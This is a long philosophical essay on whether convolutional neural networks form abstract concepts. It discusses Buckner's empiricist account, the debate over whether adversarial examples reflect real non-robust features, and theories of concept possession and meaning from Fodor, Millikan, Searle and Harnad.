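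The example is about position, which is the easiest case. Buckner writes as though pooling also handles size and rotation. It can if it combines the outputs of filters for different sizes and angles, but most classifiers pool each filter's grid separately, so their tolerance to rotation has to come mainly from what the later filters learn. Buckner also notes that researchers disagree about whether max-pooling is needed at all. He holds only that a network needs some way to treat different appearances of a feature alike.

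If this is right, it fills the gap in Locke's account. Nobody has to tell the network what to leave out, because training adjusts the weights until differences that don't help predict the labels have less effect. Buckner defines abstraction relative to a set of tasks. One representation is more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the variation that a system must overcome to succeed at those tasks. Which variation is incidental depends on the task. For example, orientation is incidental when recognizing chairs but not when reading digits, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

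Locke's sentence about triangles then makes sense. The general idea of a triangle is a region in a transformed space, where equilateral and scalene triangles lie close together and squares lie elsewhere. The region covers all kinds of triangle but is not a picture of any of them. Buckner suggests that the nearest thing to a picture of such a region is a Cubist painting like Picasso's *L'Aficionado* (1912), which puts elements of bullfighting in roughly the right places without resembling any particular scene.

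### From the category back to an example

Hume's puzzle was about going back from the general idea to a suitable example. Buckner proposes that a system that has learned to unfold the regions could also fold them up again, turning a point in the "chair" region back into an image of a particular chair. By 2015 a network could generate images of new chairs from many angles, including chairs intermediate between two existing designs.

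Pooling discards information, however. After one round, the table's first two rows are the same, so the result does not show which one to restore. The programs that generate pictures compensate with assumptions about what images usually look like, or with extra layers trained for the purpose. Inception v3 has no such layers. There is therefore good evidence that related networks can work backward to an image, but it does not show that an ordinary classifier can.

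Generating an image may also answer a different question from the one that troubled Hume's critics. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2024 conference commentary on Buckner's later book, takes up a problem posed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone who has learned to associate bells with food thinks of food on hearing a bell, and an empiricist has to explain how the past association causes that thought. A program that turns the general idea of a bell into a picture of one doesn't explain why hearing a bell makes anyone think of food.

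### How much Buckner claims

Buckner's main evidence that networks form abstract categories is their success at finding chairs. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and called the missing abstraction "the essence of intelligence". By the time Buckner wrote, several networks could find the chairs in a standard collection of cluttered photographs with 50% to 70% accuracy. Chairs were the hardest of the collection's 20 categories. If Brooks thought the task would remain out of reach, he was wrong, but success at it doesn't show that a network knows what chairs are for.

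His second example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined networks with a search through possible moves, but even without the search, one of its networks won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. Buckner attributes this to patterns on the board that stay much the same when rotated or shifted. Since AlphaGo received the positions as symbols rather than images, he infers that this kind of abstraction isn't confined to vision.

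Buckner says that networks model one important component of intelligence, and that general intelligence may need others. He claims only that each network has its own way of grouping things, not that it has concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correctness. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the same reading of Buckner. It also reports that the philosopher López-Rubio similarly argues that networks learn categories of natural objects without human supervision, while leaving open whether these are proper concepts.

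So Buckner could accept much of what Lake and Murphy say about knives and umbrellas. But he would conclude less from the printed turtle than the critics do. For Buckner, adversarial examples show that networks and human vision differ in detail, but they may not matter to someone who wants to explain how mammals in general sort things under natural conditions. He compares a theory of grammar, which nobody faults for failing to predict the mistakes people make when short of oxygen. (In later work he argues that some of these errors track real patterns that people cannot see.)

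The comparison is reasonable for the turtle, but it works less well for Alcorn's overturned school bus, because Buckner expects networks to learn to ignore incidental features such as rotation. He can answer that networks have to learn this tolerance and do so only partly. That is consistent with his theory, but it means a network's category may not extend far beyond its training photographs.

Buckner is similarly cautious about comparing networks with the brain. Later research did not find the two distinct wiring patterns that Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for their two types of cell. A 2018 study by DiCarlo and others found that networks predicted the broad pattern of people's visual confusions, but that monkeys' performance was a better predictor of how people did on individual images. Buckner therefore claims only that brains and networks share a general method, in which steps that pick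 out features alternate with steps that tolerate variation.

### From abstraction to a theory of the mind

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) turns the argument about categories into a theory of how minds acquire knowledge. Critics such as Marcus associate empiricism with a blank slate, a mind that begins with almost no structure. Buckner replies that Locke and Hume never believed in such a mind. They denied that people are born with ideas, but freely assumed inborn abilities such as memory, imagination and reflection.

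Hume held that all simple ideas start as copies of sensory impressions. Buckner instead thinks the mind's simple concepts first arise when general-purpose operations, those not tied in advance to a subject such as faces or animals, transform sensory input. He therefore disagrees with those who think infants start with a grasp of objects, though he considers Spelke's short list of inborn concepts a moderate position and doesn't think the two sides are very far apart.

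Marcus has argued that convolutional networks already depart from empiricism, because their designers build in the assumption that a feature matters in the same way wherever it appears. Yann LeCun's 1989 paper described this assumption as prior knowledge of the task. Buckner judges the assumption by how widely it applies. It is useful for both photographs and positions in Go, and it contains nothing about turtles or chairs. He proposes to settle the larger dispute by building some systems with inborn knowledge of particular subjects and others with only general abilities, then comparing them. A fair comparison would have to count practice as well as scores, because the network needed many more hours of practice at Frostbite than the human player did.

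Besides perception, the book covers other abilities, including memory, imagination, attention and social understanding, and pairs each with a type of network that might model it. Buckner calls this scheme a domain-general modular architecture. Brain Inspired's podcast episode *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* summarizes the hope that a handful of such abilities, working together flexibly, would add up to something people would call intelligent.

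*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* gives reason to doubt that this is enough for combining ideas. It cites tests of CLIP, a 2021 network that matches pictures with text. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time on phrases like "red cube". It was right only 31.4% of the time on unfamiliar combinations of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and never on unfamiliar relations, such as a cube behind a cylinder. CLIP is one early design, so these results may not hold for later networks. But they show that a network can reliably group red things and cubes and still fail to represent which thing is red or which one is behind.

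### Lopes's objection

Jesse Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of how networks work but argues that if they really abstract in the way the empiricist theory describes, the philosopher Edmund Husserl's objection to that theory applies to them too.

A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. Husserl pointed out that everything belongs to many such "circles of similars", so an account of general ideas must explain what distinguishes one circle from another. Saying that the first circle contains red things and the second contains triangles uses the general ideas "red" and "triangle", which the account was supposed to explain. An account that refers only to similarity has to say that this resemblance is like certain earlier ones, and then it has to explain in what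 respect those were alike, so the same question comes up at every step.

Lopes draws a second argument from this, which he also finds in Fodor. Having a concept means having the same content in mind on different occasions, since otherwise nobody could use it in a chain of reasoning. Networks build categories from similarity, but two things are similar only in some respect, and that respect must be the same in both. Explaining sameness of content by similarity is therefore circular.

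He also doubts that networks represent objects. He borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's standard that representing an object requires identity and quantification, the logical resources for saying that this is the same one as before, that there are two of them, or that all of them have some property. Inception v3 may give exactly the same scores to two photographs of one turtle as to two photographs of different turtles that look alike. By Quine's standard, the network responds to something turtle-like without representing any turtle. Lopes proposes adding a second system of discrete symbols, a "language of thought", which the network's learned categories would trigger.

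Buckner's theory suggests a reply to the regress. A machine can sort coins by diameter without an idea of diameter, because the width of its slots fixes the respect in which it groups them. A network's weights can likewise fix the respect in which it groups images. The filter in the five-pixel example responds to edges because of its two weights, without having to compare each edge with earlier ones. In a trained network, the weights come from reducing errors on labelled photographs. The chain of explanation therefore ends with a physical mechanism and the history that produced it.

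Experiments also suggest that convolutional networks depend less on shared features than both their supporters and their critics have tended to assume. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes convolutional networks that extended what they had learned to test items with no features in common with the training items. This weakens the idea that a network can only group things that look alike, though it doesn't show that the network has anything like a concept of identity or quantification.

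Lopes can fairly answer that a coin sorter doesn't think about diameter, and that sorting things by a property isn't enough to have a concept of it. He could add that people had already decided which ImageNet photographs belonged under "box turtle", so the grouping came from them. A defender of networks might respond that children also learn what counts as a turtle partly from adults who already know.

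Buckner says less about objects. Some of the networks he cites draw a separate box around each chair in a photograph, which is a first step toward telling one chair from two, but a box doesn't establish that a chair in one photograph is the same chair as in another. He concedes that networks may need additional components to grasp properties such as number and logical validity, and he names quantification as one resource they might lack. Lopes allows that researchers can set his arguments aside if they use "concept" loosely and don't mean to explain logical thought. Buckner says from the outset that he isn't explaining concepts in Frege's sense, so Lopes's objection doesn't undermine most of Buckner's claim about sorting.

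Whether networks pick out individuals would matter more in the argument about the turtle. If recognising a turtle requires representing it as one individual among others of its kind, then Inception v3 did not recognise even the unaltered 3D-printed turtle. But Lopes groups networks with animals and infants, which Quine described as able to respond to things without yet picking out individuals. If recognition requires picking out individuals, a pigeon that reliably tells hawks from other birds might not recognise a hawk either.

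## The view that the networks' errors track real patterns people cannot see

When Buckner explained how networks form categories, he set adversarial examples aside as a difference of detail between networks and human vision. He took them more seriously in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), mainly because of experiments by a group at MIT. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that when a classifier labels an altered photograph of a dog as a frog, it is often responding to a pattern that the alteration added and that is associated with frogs in ordinary photographs. People can't see the pattern, so the answer looks absurd to them.

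Training keeps any pattern that lowers the error, so it does not favor features people recognize, such as ears and tails. If a faint texture predicts the label equally well, the network will use that too.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a classifier with two labels. Let $y$ be +1 for a turtle and −1 for a rifle. A feature $f$ is any rule that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry the thing in it looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that for some $\rho$ above zero

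$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is robust if it still goes with the label after an attacker has altered every picture in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations, usually all those below a certain size, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test because it predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but it fails the second because a small alteration can make it point to the wrong label.

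A feature can be both reliable and easy to reverse. Suppose a faint pattern shifts each of the 268,203 numbers in every turtle photograph up or down by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rifle photographs contain the reverse pattern. Everything else in a picture makes each number vary by about 0.1, so any single number is a weak clue. But a feature that adds up all the numbers, each multiplied by the sign of its shift in the turtle pattern, has a signal of 268 against random variation of about 52. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.98 out of a possible 1. An attacker who moves each number by 0.002 against the turtle pattern turns it into the rifle pattern, and the usefulness drops to −0.98. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so a real pattern of this kind would be less reliable.

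### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the usual remedy for adversarial examples, lowers the average error on the worst permitted version of each photograph:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the error. The program alternates between two jobs. It first holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging alteration, which Ilyas and colleagues did in seven small steps, each in the direction that raised the error. It then holds the altered picture fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the error on it, using the true label. A feature that an attacker can reverse now does more harm than good, so the network learns to rely on it less.

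Most of their results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as dog, frog and ship. They limited the total size of an alteration to 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture, an alteration of that size changes each colour value by about 0.009, or a little more than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary classifier and then chose a new label for each training photograph. They altered each photograph slightly until the classifier gave it the new label, and stored it under that label. To a person, the altered collection looks like the original with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on only this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

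They made two versions. In the first, the program drew the new labels at random. In the second, it replaced each label with the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". They also ran both versions on part of ImageNet, with the labels merged into nine groups, such as "turtle", which combines the five turtle labels.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine ImageNet groups |
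|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved one place | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because more than half of the labels in the nine groups are kinds of dog.

The last row is the most surprising. Every visible dog in that training set was labeled "frog", so a network that learned from what people can see would call new dogs frogs. On CIFAR-10, the new network's answers matched the moved labels only 16.2% of the time and the true ones 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues then rebuilt the set with alterations computed against an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. This time the new network's answers followed what people can see, matching the moved labels 65.5% of the time and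 the true ones 5.8%.

The finding would also explain Szegedy and colleagues' observation that an alteration made for one network often fools another. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered set, the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

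### Taking the patterns out

The other experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activity of its last layer before the scores, $g(x)$, for each training photograph $x$. They then started from an unrelated photograph and changed it, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activity:

$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2.$$

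The new picture $x_r$ kept the label of $x$ and should contain the features the robust network uses. Anything left over from the unrelated photograph has no connection with the label. As a control, they made a second set the same way using an ordinary network. Ordinary training on these sets gave the following results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
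|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, data rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, data rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made the network much harder to fool. It also lowered accuracy by about ten points, as one would expect if the missing patterns had been useful. But the control set, which was rebuilt without removing those patterns, lowered accuracy by almost eight points, so most of the loss probably comes from the rebuilding. Adversarial training on the original data gives cleaner evidence, since it lowers accuracy by 4.4 points with no rebuilding.

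### Whether the first result is a leak

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network learns from the old one through the labels. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 photographs it got wrong, unaltered, and used its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes labelled 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

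Wallace then used a network trained to read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothes and these labels, read 91% of real digits correctly. Engineers call this kind of training distillation. A trained network's answers carry information about what it has learned, and another network can recover some of it even when every answer is wrong.

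In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the description but not the conclusion. The new network in their experiments could have a different design from the old one, so it couldn't be copying weights. It could take over only the old network's features, and those would help with new photographs only if they predicted the correct label. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network might have linked green backgrounds with frogs. It would then label a horse in a field "frog", and a network trained on that mistake would learn the same link, which would help it recognize real frogs.

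This answer seems right, though it doesn't fully settle the matter. The information does come from the first network, but that network got it from correctly labelled photographs. Wallace's result is still a partial objection, because a green background is visible to people. Learning from wrong labels therefore doesn't by itself show that the patterns are invisible. That part of the claim depends on how small the alterations were and on the comparison with the adversarially trained network.

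The version with random labels has its own weakness, because pushing a picture towards "frog" may add a faint trace of features people would recognise if they were stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the version with moved labels to rule this out, since its visible features favour the wrong answer.

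In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the true label. These alterations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary alterations fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the experiment with moved labels using these alterations, the new network correctly labelled only 2.5% of the test photographs.

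This result supports Ilyas and colleagues against Wallace, because Nakkiran's labels also came from a trained network, yet the new network learned nothing useful from them. But it also limits their claim, and they replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples arise from useful features. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary alterations suggest another limit, which is that networks don't prefer invisible patterns over visible ones for every kind of attack. With one common way of measuring the size of the alterations, his new network matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the moved labels 40.4%.

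### Later evidence

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds of adversarial example in ordinary attacks. Very small alterations often exploit a quirk of one network, while larger ones mostly use patterns that other networks share. The two kinds also react differently to flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the picture. Ordinary alterations kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after these changes. Alterations made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to the right answer. The printed turtle, which stayed a "rifle" from most angles, looks more like the ordinary alterations, though its makers had searched for a colouring that would fool the network from many angles.

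Crawford and colleagues also repeated the rebuilding experiment and tested the resulting network with stronger attacks. The network trained on rebuilt data labelled only 2.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features.

The patterns may also be less useful outside labelling. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried them with networks that learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. Non-robust features were of little use to these networks, whereas robust ones transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

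Another possible explanation for the experiment with wrong labels is superposition, the overlap of a network's features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes that the alterations encode combinations of useful features. A second network could learn something useful from those combinations even if no single hidden pattern in the photographs stood for "frog".

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) supports the claim that ordinary data contain such patterns and extends it to medical images. It contrasts the noise-like features of an ordinary classifier with the stable, more anatomical features of a robust one.

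These patterns can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained (robust) one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was correct on 10.0% of them and the robust network alone on 4.3%, so whatever the ordinary network uses that the robust one doesn't helps it on balance. When Zhang and colleagues blurred away the fine detail in the 4.3%, the ordinary network labelled 31.8% of those photographs correctly. Some of this recovery may be luck, since the network had got them all wrong before and could only improve. The effect of the fine detail also depended on its original setting. When they transplanted it into other photographs, the network gave those photographs the same wrong label just 0.17% of the time.

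### Patterns the instrument makes

Researchers have mostly treated non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns in the world. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with what it measures. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch because of the Doppler shift. Someone who doesn't understand this effect will think the horn changed its note, but someone who does can use the drop to work out the train's speed.

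Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series builds up a signal by adding smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the series is

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \frac{\sin 5x}{5} + \dots\right).$$

With five waves, the sum overshoots after each jump, peaking at 1.18 a tenth of the way along the flat stretch. With 125 waves, it still peaks at 1.18, but only 1/250 of the way along. Adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is therefore a good guide to where the signal jumps, although it exaggerates the signal's height.

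A network's layers might produce similar artefacts when they process photographs. These patterns would predict the label, because turtles and rifles would produce different ones, but they would depend as much on the network's filters and thresholds as on the objects. Buckner recommends looking for the same pattern across many designs and training methods, since an artefact should appear only under the conditions that produce it. The evidence so far is mixed. Five designs learned from the same altered pictures, which counts against an artefact of any single design. But the patterns did not transfer to other ways of training, which makes an artefact of labelling more plausible.

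### Green, grue and natural features

The dispute resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Yet the first generalisation predicts blue emeralds after $t$.

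English speakers have to mention a time to define "grue" but not "green", because they learned "green" and "blue" first. Suppose "bleen" means blue before $t$ and green afterwards. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards", and would think "green" was the word that mentioned a time. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning that they have long used it to make predictions.

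Nakkiran makes much the same point about classifiers. He complains that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. The two differ only on pictures outside the data, just as green and grue differ only after $t$. Ordinary photographs alone can't show which one a learner should have picked up.

W. V. Quine thought evolution gave people a better reason than habit to trust their sense of similarity. Ancestors who grouped things in ways that predicted food and danger were more likely to survive, so the similarities people notice are probably a decent guide to the world. This gives some support to the human way of seeing turtles, but it doesn't show that other groupings fail to predict. Quine also expected sciences to gradually give up the everyday sense of similarity as they matured. Chemistry, for instance, groups diamond with the graphite in pencils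 because both are carbon.

Buckner thinks neural networks may find real patterns that people cannot grasp, such as ones that help to predict how a protein folds. Similarly, many birds have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three, and can see differences in plumage that people miss. Those differences are real and may matter a great deal to a bird choosing a mate. If the network's patterns are also real, calling them "non-robust" would describe the limits of human vision as well as a weakness of the network. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar point when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes should make no difference.

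With turtles, though, people also decide what the label covers. A network could correctly detect a pattern common in photographs of rifles and still be wrong to label the picture "rifle", because the word refers to guns, not the pattern.

If the patterns are real, the classifier's mistake comes from a cue that usually goes with the label but also appears in an image where the label is wrong, so the mistake is not random. But a classifier can use such a cue without understanding the category. Someone who could tell French books from English ones by the smell of the glue might sort a whole library correctly without reading either language, but would make mistakes once a binder changed the glue.

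A turtle's visible shape is also only a cue, since a plastic toy turtle has it too. People can discover that the toy is plastic and stop treating it as an animal. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues measure only which labels a network gives, so they are no evidence that a classifier can correct itself in that way.

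## What having a concept requires beyond sorting images

Someone who learns that a turtle is plastic can conclude that it won't need feeding and can spend the winter in the shed. Drawing these conclusions requires combining the idea of a turtle with other ideas, which a system that only sorted pictures couldn't do. Philosophers disagree about how much of this ability is required to have a concept. In a review of *The Conceptual Mind*, Genone finds it hard to name a foundational scientific concept that experts dispute more than the concept of a concept.

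A demanding definition of a concept would settle the question before anyone examined a network. If concepts required consciousness, for example, few people would credit Inception v3 with any. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) therefore prefers modest conditions that some animals could meet. These conditions are a fairer test of a plain classifier, one that, like Inception v3, has fixed weights and only scores labels.

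### Recombining ideas

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint: anyone who can think that the turtle is asleep and that the dog is hungry must also be able to think that the turtle is hungry and that the dog is asleep. On this view, thoughts have parts that a thinker can recombine, so someone with concepts of ten things and ten properties can think a hundred thoughts. By contrast, a classifier with a thousand labels can give only a thousand answers, and adding another requires a new output and more training.

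Evans had human thought in mind, but Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, looks for a kind of recombination that doesn't need language. In an example Boge takes from her, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third as a threat. A fixed reaction to each animal would not explain this. It seems the dog represents the individuals separately from the roles and can pair them differently as circumstances change.

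Camp (2021) describes a contrasting case in vervet monkeys, where each type of predator triggers its own type of representation, which leads to its own type of action. She writes that this is a system, but a thin one, because each representation is an independent unit. ImageNet's labels are thin in the same way. They include "red fox", "red wolf" and "red wine", but the three outputs share no part that stands for red, and none of them can combine with "turtle".

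The layers before the output may do better. Some of a network's internal activity could well correlate with redness and some with shells. But Inception v3's final layer receives only one number from each grid, so it can't determine which thing was red unless an earlier layer has already combined the information about redness and shells. The network can use whatever the earlier layers combine only to raise or lower the same thousand scores.

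### Thinking about what isn't there

Camp also requires that a thinker can use a representation when nothing in view prompts it. Many animals meet this condition, since they can travel by a new route to food they can't see. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as Plug & Play Devices*, thinks research has concentrated on categorisation partly because experiments are easier to design when participants respond to a stimulus. He thinks it is just as important that people use concepts to work out what to do or what is true without a stimulus. Meini and Paternoster, in *A Bottom-up Approach to Concept Possession*, likewise make "off-line processing" one of four requirements.

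A plain classifier doesn't meet this condition at all, because it computes only when it receives a picture. Between pictures, it keeps the weights that let it respond to turtles, but it does no processing related to turtles.

### What Alex could say about two objects

The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught an African Grey parrot named Alex to use English words. By the time of the experiments in Pepperberg (1987), *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, he could tell more than 80 objects apart by name. Pepperberg showed him pairs of objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter. For a red triangle and a red circle, as Scientific American explains, the right answers are "color" to the first question and "shape" to the second, so he couldn't succeed by learning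 one answer for each pair. The tests also included objects and colors he had not seen in earlier tests.

Based on Alex's performance, Newen and Bartels (2007) proposed in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* that an animal needs a small network of concepts to have any one of them. Boge sets out this condition in detail. To have the concept of red, the animal must also have a concept of a contrasting colour, such as green, and at least two contrasting concepts of another sort, such as round and square, which combine with the colours but not with each other. It must also be able to identify the same property in a new object, and do more than group things that look alike.

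Inception v3 has only part of such a network. Its labels contrast with one another, since the softmax lowers the probability of every other label when it raises that of "box turtle". But they all belong to one list of kinds of thing, and the model can't answer any question about a picture except which of those labels fits. The softmax also makes labels compete when two of them apply, as with a photograph of a desk and a computer mouse.

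This is partly due to its outputs. An engineer could train a similar network with one set of outputs for colour and another for shape, then add a few lines of code that compare two pictures and report what matches. The resulting system would pass a version of Alex's test but couldn't use "red" for anything else, so the condition is informative only if the network of concepts has more than one use.

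The philosopher Robert Brandom would deny that even Alex the parrot had concepts. According to *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* (2020), he compares parrots with thermostats because neither grasps what follows from its response, for instance that whatever is red is coloured. The paper defends Alex against this comparison, using Pepperberg's experiments. A plain classifier is much closer to the thermostat, since it has no step at which it could use one answer as a reason for another.

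### What makes an answer a mistake

These conditions concern what a system can do with a representation of turtles. They presuppose that the representation is of turtles rather than something else, and it is surprisingly hard to say what would make this true.

Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, summarise one part of Jerry Fodor's theory of content as "meaning is information". Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, explains that on this theory content consists entirely in lawlike relations between mind and world. In its crudest form, the idea is that a mental state means whatever reliably causes it, much as smoke indicates fire.

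Fodor himself explained in the 1980s why a thought can't simply mean whatever reliably causes it. Suppose a man thinks "horse" when he sees a horse, but also when he sees a cow on a dark night. If his thought meant whatever reliably causes it, it would mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and he would be correct when he thought it about the cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the meaning becomes an "either–or" that covers every apparent mistake.

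Adversarial examples fit this pattern. Someone could colour a rifle so that a classifier labels it "box turtle". If the output means whatever causes it, it means "box turtle or rifle with this colouring", and the classifier has made no mistake. Nearly everyone calls the label an error, which requires another account of what the output means.

Fodor's own solution was that some causal links depend on others. Cows make the man think "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped making him think "horse", cows would stop too, but if he learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still make him think it. The thought therefore means "horse". At first this gives the expected result for the classifier, that its "box turtle" label means box turtle, since the coloured rifle gets that label only because training linked it to photographs of turtles. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right about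 invisible patterns, the rifle's label and part of the response to real turtles may depend on the same pattern. That pattern then begins to look like a better candidate for what the output means.

The main alternative appeals to function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske developed theories in which representations have functions too, and Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, extends the idea to trained networks. Whether a state is correct depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to do. Training selected Inception v3's weights for matching people's labels, so its "box turtle" output has the function of indicating box turtles, and it fails to do so when the picture shows a rifle.

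Critics of such theories often cite the frog, which snaps at small dark moving things, including lead pellets rolled past it. Its ancestors survived because the small dark things around them were mostly flies. Evolution could have selected a fly detector, which the pellet fools, or a detector of small dark things, which responds to the pellet correctly. Fodor argued that selection can't distinguish the two, since flies and small dark things went together throughout the frog's history. Likewise, training can't distinguish a turtle detector from a detector of domed shells, or of any invisible pattern that went with turtles in the training photographs.

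Millikan answers that the snapping was useful because flies, unlike darkness, were food. The classifier's case is roughly similar, since its answers counted as successes when they agreed with labels that workers had checked against a definition of an animal, and the definition did not mention invisible patterns. I think this is enough to make the altered rifle a mistake, but the standard comes from the workers and the engineers who used their votes.

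Dretske suggested in 1986 how a creature might come to have a standard of its own. A person can recognise a turtle by its shell, by the scrape of its claws or because somebody says there is one in the box, and can learn new signs at any time and drop any that prove misleading. No fixed list covers all the signs that could make the person think of turtles, but turtles are what the signs have in common. A plain classifier keeps the signs it had when training stopped, and it has no way to find out that an answer is wrong, even though people can say so.

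### The Chinese room and the dictionary

John Searle's 1980 argument concerns programs in general. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. He understands no Chinese, yet he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program works on symbols by their form, and form alone never gives them meaning.

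The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system. The room, the rulebook and the man together might understand Chinese, just as a person may understand it although no single brain cell does. Freeborn frames this as a question about where the agent's boundaries lie. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply think this shows only that the man wouldn't understand Chinese, since a program he runs in his head could have abilities he lacks. The dispute depends on whether one trusts Searle's intuition that nothing in the scene understands, and people have disagreed about that for more than forty years.

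Other critics of Searle's Chinese room argument conceded that the room was too cut off from the world and proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols. The man inside would still follow rules without knowing that some of the symbols came from a camera.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argued that for a symbol to mean something to the system that uses it, some symbols must connect to things by some means other than definition.

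His solution had two stages. The system first learns to recognise kinds of things from sensory input, and he suggested neural networks as a likely way to do this. The names of these kinds then serve as basic symbols, which the system can combine to form others. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight.

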